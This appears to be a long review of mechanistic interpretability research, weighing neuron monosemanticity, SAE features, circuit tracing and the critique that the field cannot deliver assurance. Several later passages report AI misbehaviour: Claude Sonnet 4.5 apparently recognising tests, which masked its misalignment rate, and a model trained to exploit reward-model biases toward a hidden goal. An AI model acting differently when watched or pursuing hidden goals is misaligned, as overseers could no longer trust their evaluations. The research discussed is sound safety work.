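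The estimate comes from preliminary audits, and he says it depends on the layer, on how one treats weak activations, and on what one counts as one thing. The Titanic neuron, for instance, also fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines. In smaller samples that he examined more closely, considering only strong activations, about 97% of cases were not arbitrary mixtures. He regards a single score as a rough guide and included one because early reviewers wanted a number.

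An average over layers may also hide differences between them. An earlier study of seven language models, listed by the research training programme MATS, found that early layers used combinations of neurons to represent many features in superposition, while middle layers seemed to have neurons dedicated to particular high-level features.

The contrast with 2023 is still striking. Bricken and colleagues' median neuron scored 0 out of 14, and Cammarata says that in his own project at OpenAI, only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure. Since then, at least the models, the tools and the standard have changed. Running the new procedure on GPT-2 XL would show how much of the improvement comes from the models, and applying the 2023 rubric to Qwen3-32B would show how much comes from the standard.

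### Removing weak activations

In November 2026, Goodfire published more detailed evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Cammarata is one of the paper's five authors. The model is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer divides its neurons into groups called experts and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

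Tigges and colleagues first set the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations to zero on every forward pass, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. If the loss were 2, it would rise by 0.058, and the probability that the model assigns to the correct token would typically fall by about 6%, a modest but not negligible change. They also discuss using "double-negative" activations (presumably those in the last row of the table above) to restore the model's reasoning, so some weak activations evidently matter for harder tasks.

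This experiment measures which activations matter and doesn't directly show what they mean. A neuron that fired strongly on both Socrates and Los Angeles would still have both meanings. But the result supports judging neurons mainly by their strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

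To study what a neuron means, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive it in a given context and which later ones use its output, then grouped these patterns into modes, each representing one function. Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's effect. "Most" is a weaker claim than Cammarata's 90%, and it is about functions; Tigges and colleagues treat the similarity of the texts that activate a neuron as a secondary question. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, such as a Colorado neuron that has a rare mode for tornadoes.

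### Testing the descriptions

Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them. They tested the descriptions in several ways, each of which would be hard for a bad description to pass. The last column of the table gives a way a neuron with two unrelated meanings could still do well.

| Use of the description | Result | How a second meaning could escape notice |
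|---|---|---|
| Telling passages that activate the neuron from random text | 95% correct | It is rare |
| Simulating strong activations token by token | Recovers 73% of the restorable damage from ablation | The description lists it |
| Writing text that activates the neuron | Stronger activations than in 10 billion tokens of text | The text needs only one meaning |

A neuron could have a second meaning even if the judge is 95% accurate. If half of the test passages activate the neuron and the judge makes no false alarms, a 5% error rate means that it misses a tenth of the activating passages, and a second meaning could account for all of them. The test is also easy because the other passages are random text. A judge given the description "Colorado" would have more trouble ruling out passages about Utah.

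The simulation test is more impressive because it checks whether the description explains what the neuron does for the model. The researchers ablate the neuron, replace its activations with ones predicted from the description, and measure how much of the lost accuracy this restores. The 73% is a share of the loss they consider restorable, not of the whole loss caused by ablation. If ablation raised the model's loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of this were restorable, the simulation would recover about 0.006.

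These descriptions are more useful than those from 2023, when even confident explanations had high error rates. But a good description can have several parts, so the tests are better evidence that people can understand the neurons than that each neuron has one meaning.

The choice of text also matters. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a LessWrong post, praises Goodfire's work but points out that people want interpretability to predict a model's behaviour in unfamiliar situations. It suggests repeating the tests on nonsense text, jailbreaks, system prompts, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, and puzzles whose rules the model has to learn from the prompt. This is worth doing because a neuron's rare second mode may appear only in text that the original sample lacks, just as the apparent meaning of BERT's neurons changed from one collection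 of sentences to another.

### What fires a neuron and what it adds

Evidence from outside Goodfire includes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that Shone and Dunlap (2026), both at Anthropic, describe in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. It fires on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds the name "John" to the model's output, although it looks badly polysemantic when judged by its inputs. An automated description of the inputs that activate it does not mention John.

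When a neuron fires with activation $a$, it adds $aw$ to the residual stream, where $w$ is a fixed vector. The "John" neuron has strong activations only at its negative pole, so it adds $-w$ at different strengths. Each pole can therefore push the model in only one direction, whatever text activates it. Whether that direction stands for one concept or several is an open question.

Shone and Dunlap read these vectors with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which estimates the concepts that a model represents in its intermediate layers. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This is the best evidence so far that neurons are monosemantic in their effects, but the figure depends on the lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that the lens averages measurements from many positions in text, and that some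 of these measurements are noisy enough to corrupt the average. A noisy reading could hide a second concept or suggest one that isn't there.

As with the earlier example of "Socrates", the "John" neuron has one meaning if the list of concepts consists of names, and two if it consists of people. The difference matters to someone using the neuron to detect password cracking, who would get false alarms from Bible study, but not to someone who wants the model to say "John", who can ignore what normally activates the neuron.

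In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found results consistent with this view. They chose neurons using both the inputs that activate them and what they add. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. They detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAE features also tend to detect less well than such classifiers, so this comparison doesn't favour features over neurons.

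Shone and Dunlap addressed two other objections to studying neurons. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so people can still read the fact even though it is spread out.

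None of this rules out superposition in the residual stream. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes how neurons could be polysemantic without superposition, but superposition is also possible without polysemantic neurons. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 neurons, but its residual stream has only 4,096 dimensions. If the neurons together add even 10,000 distinct concepts to the residual stream, some of the directions representing those concepts must overlap. Researchers could then use readable neurons to study a model that is still in superposition.

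### More neurons per token in larger models

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated Goodfire's sparsity measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number of neurons needed still rose with model size in every family of dense models, meaning those without experts.

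| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

All of these dense models are well above Goodfire's 7.8%, partly because of what Goodfire counted. The 7.8% refers to the 320 neurons that Tigges and colleagues kept out of 4,096 in the experts chosen by the router. The model also has a shared expert that is active on every token, which they left untouched. Including it raises the share of active neurons kept to about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same limit.

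The router may also make expert neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends mostly computer code to one expert, that expert's neurons will seem to specialise in code, even if they would also respond to other text. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. It has not yet checked Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself. Even so, the router is part of the model, so a neuron that only ever receives code does have a narrow role in that model.

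The replication is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to explain everything a model does on a token, because nobody could follow an explanation involving 286,000 neurons, even if they all had perfect labels. It is less of a problem for explaining a single behaviour, which may involve far fewer neurons. It also provides no evidence about whether the neurons have one meaning, so the post's evidence does not fully support its title. A forthcoming study by inneratom-ai will test Cammarata's 90% figure by labelling neurons.

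### Doubts among other researchers

Several well-known researchers were unconvinced by Cammarata's essay, according to Newsroom America's summary. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch and said that it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Potts is not hostile to the field, and wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), a paper for a meeting that Goodfire helped to organise, that its success stories were increasing quickly. Calling the essay a hunch was harsher than the retraining experiment deserves, but he did so before Goodfire published its technical results.

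Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. This can be true even if Cammarata's 90% is right, just as someone could know what every word in a legal contract means and still not know what the contract requires. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* also reports that Cammarata accepts that some people have taken his claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

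### Whether extracted features would pass the same test

Cammarata's standard is much looser than this report's working definition of monosemanticity. He allows related offshoots, and he decides what a neuron's function is after looking at what activates it. Many extracted features that earlier researchers considered imperfect or mixed would meet his standard.

| Unit | What activates it | One concept, chosen in advance | One main job, with related offshoots |
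|---|---|---|---|
| "do it yourself" neuron | "iy", "diy" and the full phrase | No | Yes |
| Titanic neuron | The Titanic, and weakly other voyages and steam engines | Only for strong activations | Yes |
| "John" neuron | A password cracker and a Gospel author | No | Only if judged by what it adds |
| Golden Gate Bridge feature | The bridge, and weakly other San Francisco landmarks | Only for strong activations | Yes |
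| "Transform" feature in an embedding model | Mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films | No | Probably |
| Pug feature in a vision-language model | Pictures of pugs and the word "umpire" | No | No |

The clearest example is the "transform" feature, which Peng and colleagues treated as a mixture that a wider dictionary should separate. Under Cammarata's standard, it could easily count as one neuron-like unit that first responded to the letters "transform" and came to respond to several things with that name. If researchers relax the standard for neurons, they have to relax it for features too, and the share of features that pass would probably rise well above what stricter tests suggest. A figure of 90% for neurons therefore doesn't show that neurons are more monosemantic than SAE features.

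This weakens the original case for extracting features, which depended on features being far more monosemantic than neurons. Sparsity no longer clearly favours features either. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and used neurons to trace circuits that affect the model's output. To compare the meanings of neurons and features fairly, the same agents would need to describe both from the same layer, using the same text and the same definition of a job.

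If neurons and SAE features did about equally well, neurons would have some practical advantages. They leave no reconstruction error, and every researcher who studies a given model gets the same neurons, whereas SAE features vary with the random seed, width and sparsity. SAE features would still be useful for concepts that the model represents only through combinations of neurons, and for the residual stream, which has no neurons.

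## The argument against mechanistic interpretability, premise by premise

In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in an essay for more mechanistic interpretability research, hoping for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. A month later, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that the returns so far had been "roughly nonexistent" and that the field should get fewer resources. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has worked on the alternative the article recommends.

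Polysemanticity is only one part of their case. Combined with arguments from interpretability researchers, it gives the following chain:

1. To understand a model part by part, people need parts that each mean one thing.
2. Neurons do not each mean one thing.
3. Extracted features often don't either.
4. Better extraction will not fix this.
5. Mechanistic interpretability therefore cannot deliver the understanding it promises.

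Much of the support for the first four claims comes from people who work on interpretability and don't accept the last one.

### 1. Understanding needs parts with one meaning

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) gives the usual reason for this premise, which is that people need to interpret features separately because they cannot think about all of them at once. The paper divides reverse engineering into four steps: splitting the network into components, describing each one, working out how they interact, and testing the descriptions. If a component has several meanings, its description will be long or wrong, and any mistake carries over into the account of how components interact. For more on these steps, the paper cites *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a survey by researchers from Anthropic, Google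 DeepMind, Apollo Research and many other groups.

The premise matters most for enumerative safety, an idea that Elhage and colleagues raised in 2022. The plan is to list all of a model's features and check whether any are dangerous, which works only if each feature's listed meaning holds wherever the feature fires.

Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind, writing for himself rather than his team, objects that a part's meaning may depend on how the network uses it. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter. The counter has a simple role, but it corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output, so nobody could identify it from examples of when it is active. Smith also studied how small language models handle grammar and found features that tracked whether a noun was singular or plural. Many of these features seemed to stand for something narrower when judged by their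 strongest activations on general text.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the field by the kind of explanation it produces, which must be causal and falsifiable, among other things. Their definition, which does not mention monosemanticity, seems right in principle, but it leaves open whether anyone can produce such explanations from polysemantic features.

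### Circuit tracing with mixed features

Ameisen and colleagues' method, circuit tracing, is the best evidence that they can. It uses a relative of the SAE called a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder reads what goes into a layer of neurons and predicts what comes out. In the cross-layer version, a feature that reads at one layer can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one:

$$\hat{y}_\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{k\to\ell}\, a_k$$

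Here $\hat{y}_\ell$ is the predicted output of the neurons in layer $\ell$, $a_k$ lists the activations of the features that read at layer $k$, and $W_{k\to\ell}$ contains the vectors those features add at layer $\ell$.

Replacing all the neurons with these features produces a "replacement model". For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so easy tokens did not inflate the figure. Because a replacement that disagrees this often is a poor guide to the original, Ameisen and colleagues study one prompt at a time and add an error term at each layer, the difference between the true output and the predicted one. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens. The replacement then gives exactly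 the original's output on that prompt.

They then draw a graph that connects the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible next tokens. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the value $a_s w_{s\to t}$, where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection on that prompt. The values of the edges into a feature add up to its total input.

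An error term has no inputs in the graph, so researchers can't trace influence back past it. Suppose an answer depends on a chain of three steps, each of which gets 80% of its input from features and tokens and 20% from error terms. Researchers can then trace only 0.8³, or 51%, of the influence on the answer back to the prompt. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' example graphs, features and tokens supplied 80% of the input to important nodes, but only 61% of the influence on the answer was traceable to the prompt.

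To make a graph readable, the researchers remove minor nodes and group features that play the same role into "supernodes". For the fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to "Digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the initial D mattered for the acronym, so the researchers treated the three as one. They also allow polysemantic features into a group if one meaning fits the prompt. Their group for the basketball player Michael Jordan included a feature that fires more strongly on the word "synergy". Since the prompt was about Jordan, the feature's other meaning did little harm.

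*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. In the introductory example, the model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". The researchers fixed their labels and groups before testing them on the original model.

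| Change to the model | Effect on other features | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Austin |
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "say a capital" hardly changes | Other state capitals |
| Suppress "say a capital" | "Say Austin" weakens | Words that are not capitals |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | "Say Sacramento" takes over from "say Austin" | Sacramento |

The California result is hard to explain unless the model uses an intermediate step for the state. The effects on other features are weaker evidence, because the intervention method guarantees some of them. The graph also has a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model combines two-step reasoning with a shortcut.

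Lindsey and colleagues chose this case because their method worked on it. The method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it explained only a small fraction of what the model did. Because it copies attention patterns without explaining them, it can leave out the most important part of the computation. When the model answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that it picked the option marked as correct, but not how it identified 1945 as correct. On a request for malware written in scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms.

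The groups also don't carry over easily from one prompt to another. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. Anyone who groups features has to decide by hand, for each prompt, which ones belong together and which of their meanings matters. Circuit tracing therefore shows that people can explain particular answers with mixed features, but not that they can label each feature once and trust the labels everywhere.

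### 2. Neurons do not have one meaning

Until recently, this premise was close to a consensus. Hendrycks and Hiscott rely on it, and Ameisen and colleagues give it as a reason for using transcoders. Cammarata and colleagues at Goodfire challenged it in late 2026. If they are right, the argument fails at this premise, because researchers would have suitable parts without extracting any.

Arora and colleagues also found that about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a test of subject–verb agreement, so a circuit made of neurons can be small enough to study. But Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoder features did better than neurons on every measure in their comparison, even after they removed the neurons' weak activations. The two studies used different models and methods, so they don't settle whether neurons or transcoder features are better.

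Readable neurons would not answer everything in Hendrycks and Hiscott's critique, since their main argument is about complexity.

### 3. Extracted features often do not either

Hendrycks and Hiscott suggest that SAEs have been disappointing because some concepts may be spread too widely across the network, or because the model's operations may not be based on human concepts at all. The tests in earlier sections support the more modest claim that many features mix concepts or miss cases, though the share that do depends heavily on the test.

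Wrong labels are a separate problem, because even a feature with only one meaning can be mislabelled. Ameisen and colleagues could check features for addition against all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They had used examples of text to label one feature as detecting sums that end in 5, but it actually detected a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. A feature for sums ending in 5 would also fire on 7 + 8. They made numerous mistakes like this in arithmetic, where the right answer is easy to check, and expect the problem to be much worse for features related to refusing requests.

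The usual reply is that features can be useful without being monosemantic. The Jordan example supports this for explaining how a model handles a single prompt. The reply is less convincing for a feature used to trigger warnings, because people would need to know everything that activates it.

### 4. Better extraction will not fix this

The results on training give this premise some support, because remedies for one kind of mixing often make another worse. But extraction methods are only a few years old, and Peng and colleagues' widest dictionaries did separate some mixed features. Critics need an argument about the models themselves to show that no improvement in these methods will be enough.

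Smith offers an argument against mechanistic interpretability. He accepts that networks represent many things as directions, which considerable evidence supports, but he doubts the strong feature hypothesis. This hypothesis holds that networks represent everything this way and that each direction stands for something people can understand in isolation. If it were true, a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe a model.

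His counterexample is AlphaZero, which plays chess partly by searching through possible future moves. Suppose it prefers move A to move B because a search 200 moves deep led to better positions after A. The program might contain no direction that represents this reason. Similarly, a bacterium acts as if it were trying to spread its genes without representing that goal anywhere. A model could therefore behave deceptively without having a deception feature for anyone to find.

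Smith would be surprised to find a literal search like AlphaZero's inside a language model, so the example shows only that such cases are possible. He works on SAEs himself and thinks they can reveal worrying representations when these exist, but he objects to treating a model as safe just because nobody has found any.

Bushnaq, in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, argues that a dictionary can fail even if every concept has its own direction. Imagine a model that represents 1,000 animals using 50 attributes, such as size and furriness. Some circuits look up facts about elephants, and others respond to anything furry. One can write the activation vector as a sum over animals or as a sum over attributes:

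$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{1000} c_i v_i = \sum_{j=1}^{50} c'_j v'_j$$

Here $v_i$ and $v'_j$ are the directions for animals and attributes, and $c_i$ and $c'_j$ are their strengths. Adding the two sums gives $2x$, so a dictionary with both sets of directions has to reduce the strengths, for example by half. The table shows how many features each kind of circuit would then appear to depend on.

| Features in the dictionary | Circuit for elephant facts | Circuit for furry things |
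|---|---|---|
| 1,000 animals | 1 | Up to 1,000 |
| 50 attributes | Up to 50 | 1 |
| Both, at half strength | Up to 51 | Up to 1,001 |

Every dictionary makes at least one of the two circuits in the imagined model look like a mess, and the dictionary that includes everything does this to both. A commenter objected that the attributes are the real units and the animals are just common combinations of them. Bushnaq replied that some of the model's circuits respond specifically to the elephant combination, and that these would be very hard to recognise in an account using only attributes. His reply seems right for the imagined model, but it is unclear whether real models work this way, and he calls his own view a guess.

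Bushnaq also thinks people underestimate how much current SAEs leave out. Suppose a model has a loss of 2, which rises to 3 when an SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations and to 13 when researchers delete the activations. By a common measure, the SAE has recovered (13 − 3)/(13 − 2), or 91%, of the loss. Yet an increase from 2 to 3 means the probability of the correct token typically falls by about 63%. Bushnaq estimated that inserting one SAE usually makes a model as bad as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. In the best result he knew of, from an SAE with 16 million features trained on GPT-4, the fraction was about a tenth.

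More training might reduce this error, but some of it may be irreducible, according to *What is the functional role of SAE errors*. An explanation that includes unexplained error terms defeats much of the purpose of looking for circuits.

Both of these objections concern dictionaries of activations. Bushnaq suggests first splitting the model's weights into simple circuits, then seeing which directions those circuits read and write. He and Lee Sharkey are among the developers of a method that tries to do this. Sharkey says in AXRP's *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (2025) that the method grew partly out of his experience with SAEs. In the animal example, this approach could find both the animals and the attributes. If it works on large models, the premise will hold for SAEs but not for extraction in general.

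### Training models to be sparse

Another option is to train models that are easier to analyze. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (November 2025) reports that a team including Leo Gao trained transformers in which most of the weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. Bricken and colleagues had earlier tried making the activations sparse instead, which still produced polysemantic neurons.

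The researchers gave the models simple hand-made tasks, removed as many components as possible while keeping the loss on each task below a target, and counted what was left as the circuit. VentureBeat's *OpenAI experiment finds that sparse models could give AI builders the tools* quotes their finding that these circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with comparable loss. The technical paper, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, contrasts these circuits with ones made of SAE-like features, which may partly reflect the researchers' choice of abstractions.

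In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao compares the new circuits with a well-known circuit from 2022, which had over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels in total. His team explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. To test a circuit, they replaced the value of everything outside it with the average over the training text, and the model could still do the task. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect because his team built new models instead of explaining an existing one.

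This is good evidence against any claim that neural networks are inherently impossible to break into understandable parts, but it helps much less with the models people use. Making the weights sparser reduces a model's capabilities, and the team had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In a summary of the work, Gao calls such models extremely expensive to train and run, and considers it unlikely that anyone will train frontier models this way. Even in the sparse models, randomly chosen neurons are generally much harder to interpret than those in the circuits.

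The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked in a comment on Gao's post how the method would scale to something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than a few neurons. Gao hopes researchers can connect a sparse model to part of an ordinary one, or learn enough from small models to simplify the study of larger ones. The team has reported preliminary results on explaining existing models, but nothing close to a full explanation of a large one.

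### 5. The programme cannot deliver what it promises

Hendrycks and Hiscott reach this conclusion mainly by comparing AI models with other complex systems. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following every molecule, and psychologists rarely explain behaviour neuron by neuron. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph, or about a kilobyte. An explanation that short would have to compress the model by a factor of about a billion. They think that much compression would lose the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

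Ameisen and colleagues' graphs show the same trade-off on a much smaller scale. The table gives four versions of the graph for a single token in an acronym. The completeness score measures the share of the input to important nodes that the graph accounts for.

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 87% |
| 137 | 83% |
| 55 | 70% |
| 27 | 58% |

One objection is that researchers don't have to understand the whole model at once. They can ask one question at a time, and the explanation of "Austin" fits in a sentence. A commenter on Gao's post gave the central reply, which is that being certain of even one answer requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates it, and that requires knowing about the rest of the model.

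Researchers could settle for answers that are well supported but not certain. The commenter thinks even these are hard to get, partly because of self-repair, in which other parts of a model compensate when researchers remove one. Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible but thinks the potential benefits justify trying. He expects knowledge of mechanisms to help most when researchers can't tell from outward behaviour which hypothesis is true, such as whether a model is scheming. He also admits that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests his field can devise.

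Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from the field's record. They cite a 2023 study in which DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, used for one task. Those components worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Potts replies that interpretability has led to many improvements, including better image classifiers and better alternatives to the transformer. These examples count against the claim that returns are "roughly nonexistent", but they mostly concern making models perform better, which is different from knowing what a model will do.

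### The pragmatic strategy

Some leading researchers now partly agree with the critics. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) explains why Google DeepMind's team gave up on complete reverse engineering as its main goal. The team was disappointed by progress and cites obstacles including superposition, self-repair and the persistent error of learned dictionaries. Models also now reason at length and use tools, so explaining one token covers very little of what they do. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast, reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious version of the field probably dead.

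In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda explains that his team now chooses problems that matter for safety and measures progress on concrete tasks. His main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed a misalignment rate of 0% in existing tests, apparently because it often recognised that it was being tested. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction associated with this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. They had found the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. Nanda uses the case to argue for simple methods.

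Hendrycks and Hiscott could reasonably cite this result in support of their argument. They recommend representation engineering, which finds and changes patterns across many neurons without first explaining each part, and subtracting a direction works in much the same way.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 critique, argues that judging interpretability by its usefulness will select for methods that beat simple baselines, whether or not they produce understanding. This is a real risk, but Nanda and colleagues' tasks can include predictions that only someone who understood the model would get right. They also don't want everyone to take their approach, and call ambitious reverse engineering "one bet among several".

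### Finding unknown concepts and acting on known ones

Nanda and colleagues still consider SAEs powerful for discovering things nobody thought to look for. When researchers already know what they want to detect or change, collecting examples of it works better than using SAEs, as DeepMind's experiments on harmful prompts suggested.

Polysemanticity helps explain the difference. A feature used for discovery only has to suggest a hypothesis, which researchers can then test in other ways. Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active before Haiku began a line of a rhyming poem, though they had expected it to improvise until the line's last word. Suppressing "rabbit" made the model write a line ending in "habit". They found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. That was enough to show that the model sometimes plans ahead, but missing half of all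 cases would make an alarm unreliable.

Features can also affect a model's behaviour in ways their labels don't suggest. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the known biases of a reward model, a system that scores answers during training. In ordinary text, one feature fired almost exclusively on discussions of these biases. But it also fired in all 100 test conversations with the assistant, and in only 1 of 100 when the same messages lacked the conversation format. Suppressing this and related features reduced one biased behaviour from about 48% to 12%. The researchers already knew about the hidden goal, which made it much easier to find.

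### No understanding or no assurance

The strong version of the conclusion that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed is that it can't give people any real understanding of models. Establishing this would require showing that every method of dividing a model into parts fails, including methods based on weights, and that partial explanations are illusory. The Sacramento experiment and the weight-sparse circuits are good evidence against the strong version. Hendrycks and Hiscott don't go that far, since they would let some research continue while planning on the assumption that it won't succeed.

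The weaker version of the argument is that interpretability cannot show that nothing important was missed. This holds as long as some of the model's computation remains unexplained and nobody can show that this part is harmless. Monosemantic features would not be enough to refute it, because a dictionary of perfectly clear features could still leave a large error term or miss a goal that the model never represents explicitly.

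Lindsey and colleagues accept the weaker version for their own method. They see a "very significant likelihood" that it would miss computation relevant to safety, so finding no problem should only slightly reduce concern. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal, and that a search for such a goal never raises false alarms. If the search finds nothing, the remaining chance depends on how often it would detect a real goal.

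| Chance of detecting a real goal | Remaining chance of a hidden goal |
|---|---|
| 25% | 7.7% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

Nobody knows how often researchers would detect the goals of a capable model that hides them. Researchers can estimate this by planting goals in models and having others search for them, but planted goals may be easier to find than ones that arise naturally.

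Other safety methods have the same weakness. Sonnet 4.5's perfect test results were also misleading, and it took work on the model's internals to show this. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda doubts that any method can provide reliable safeguards against superintelligence. He values interpretability as additional evidence whose mistakes may differ from those of behavioural tests. If two independent methods each miss half of all hidden goals, together they miss a quarter, but if both miss the same goals, the second adds nothing.
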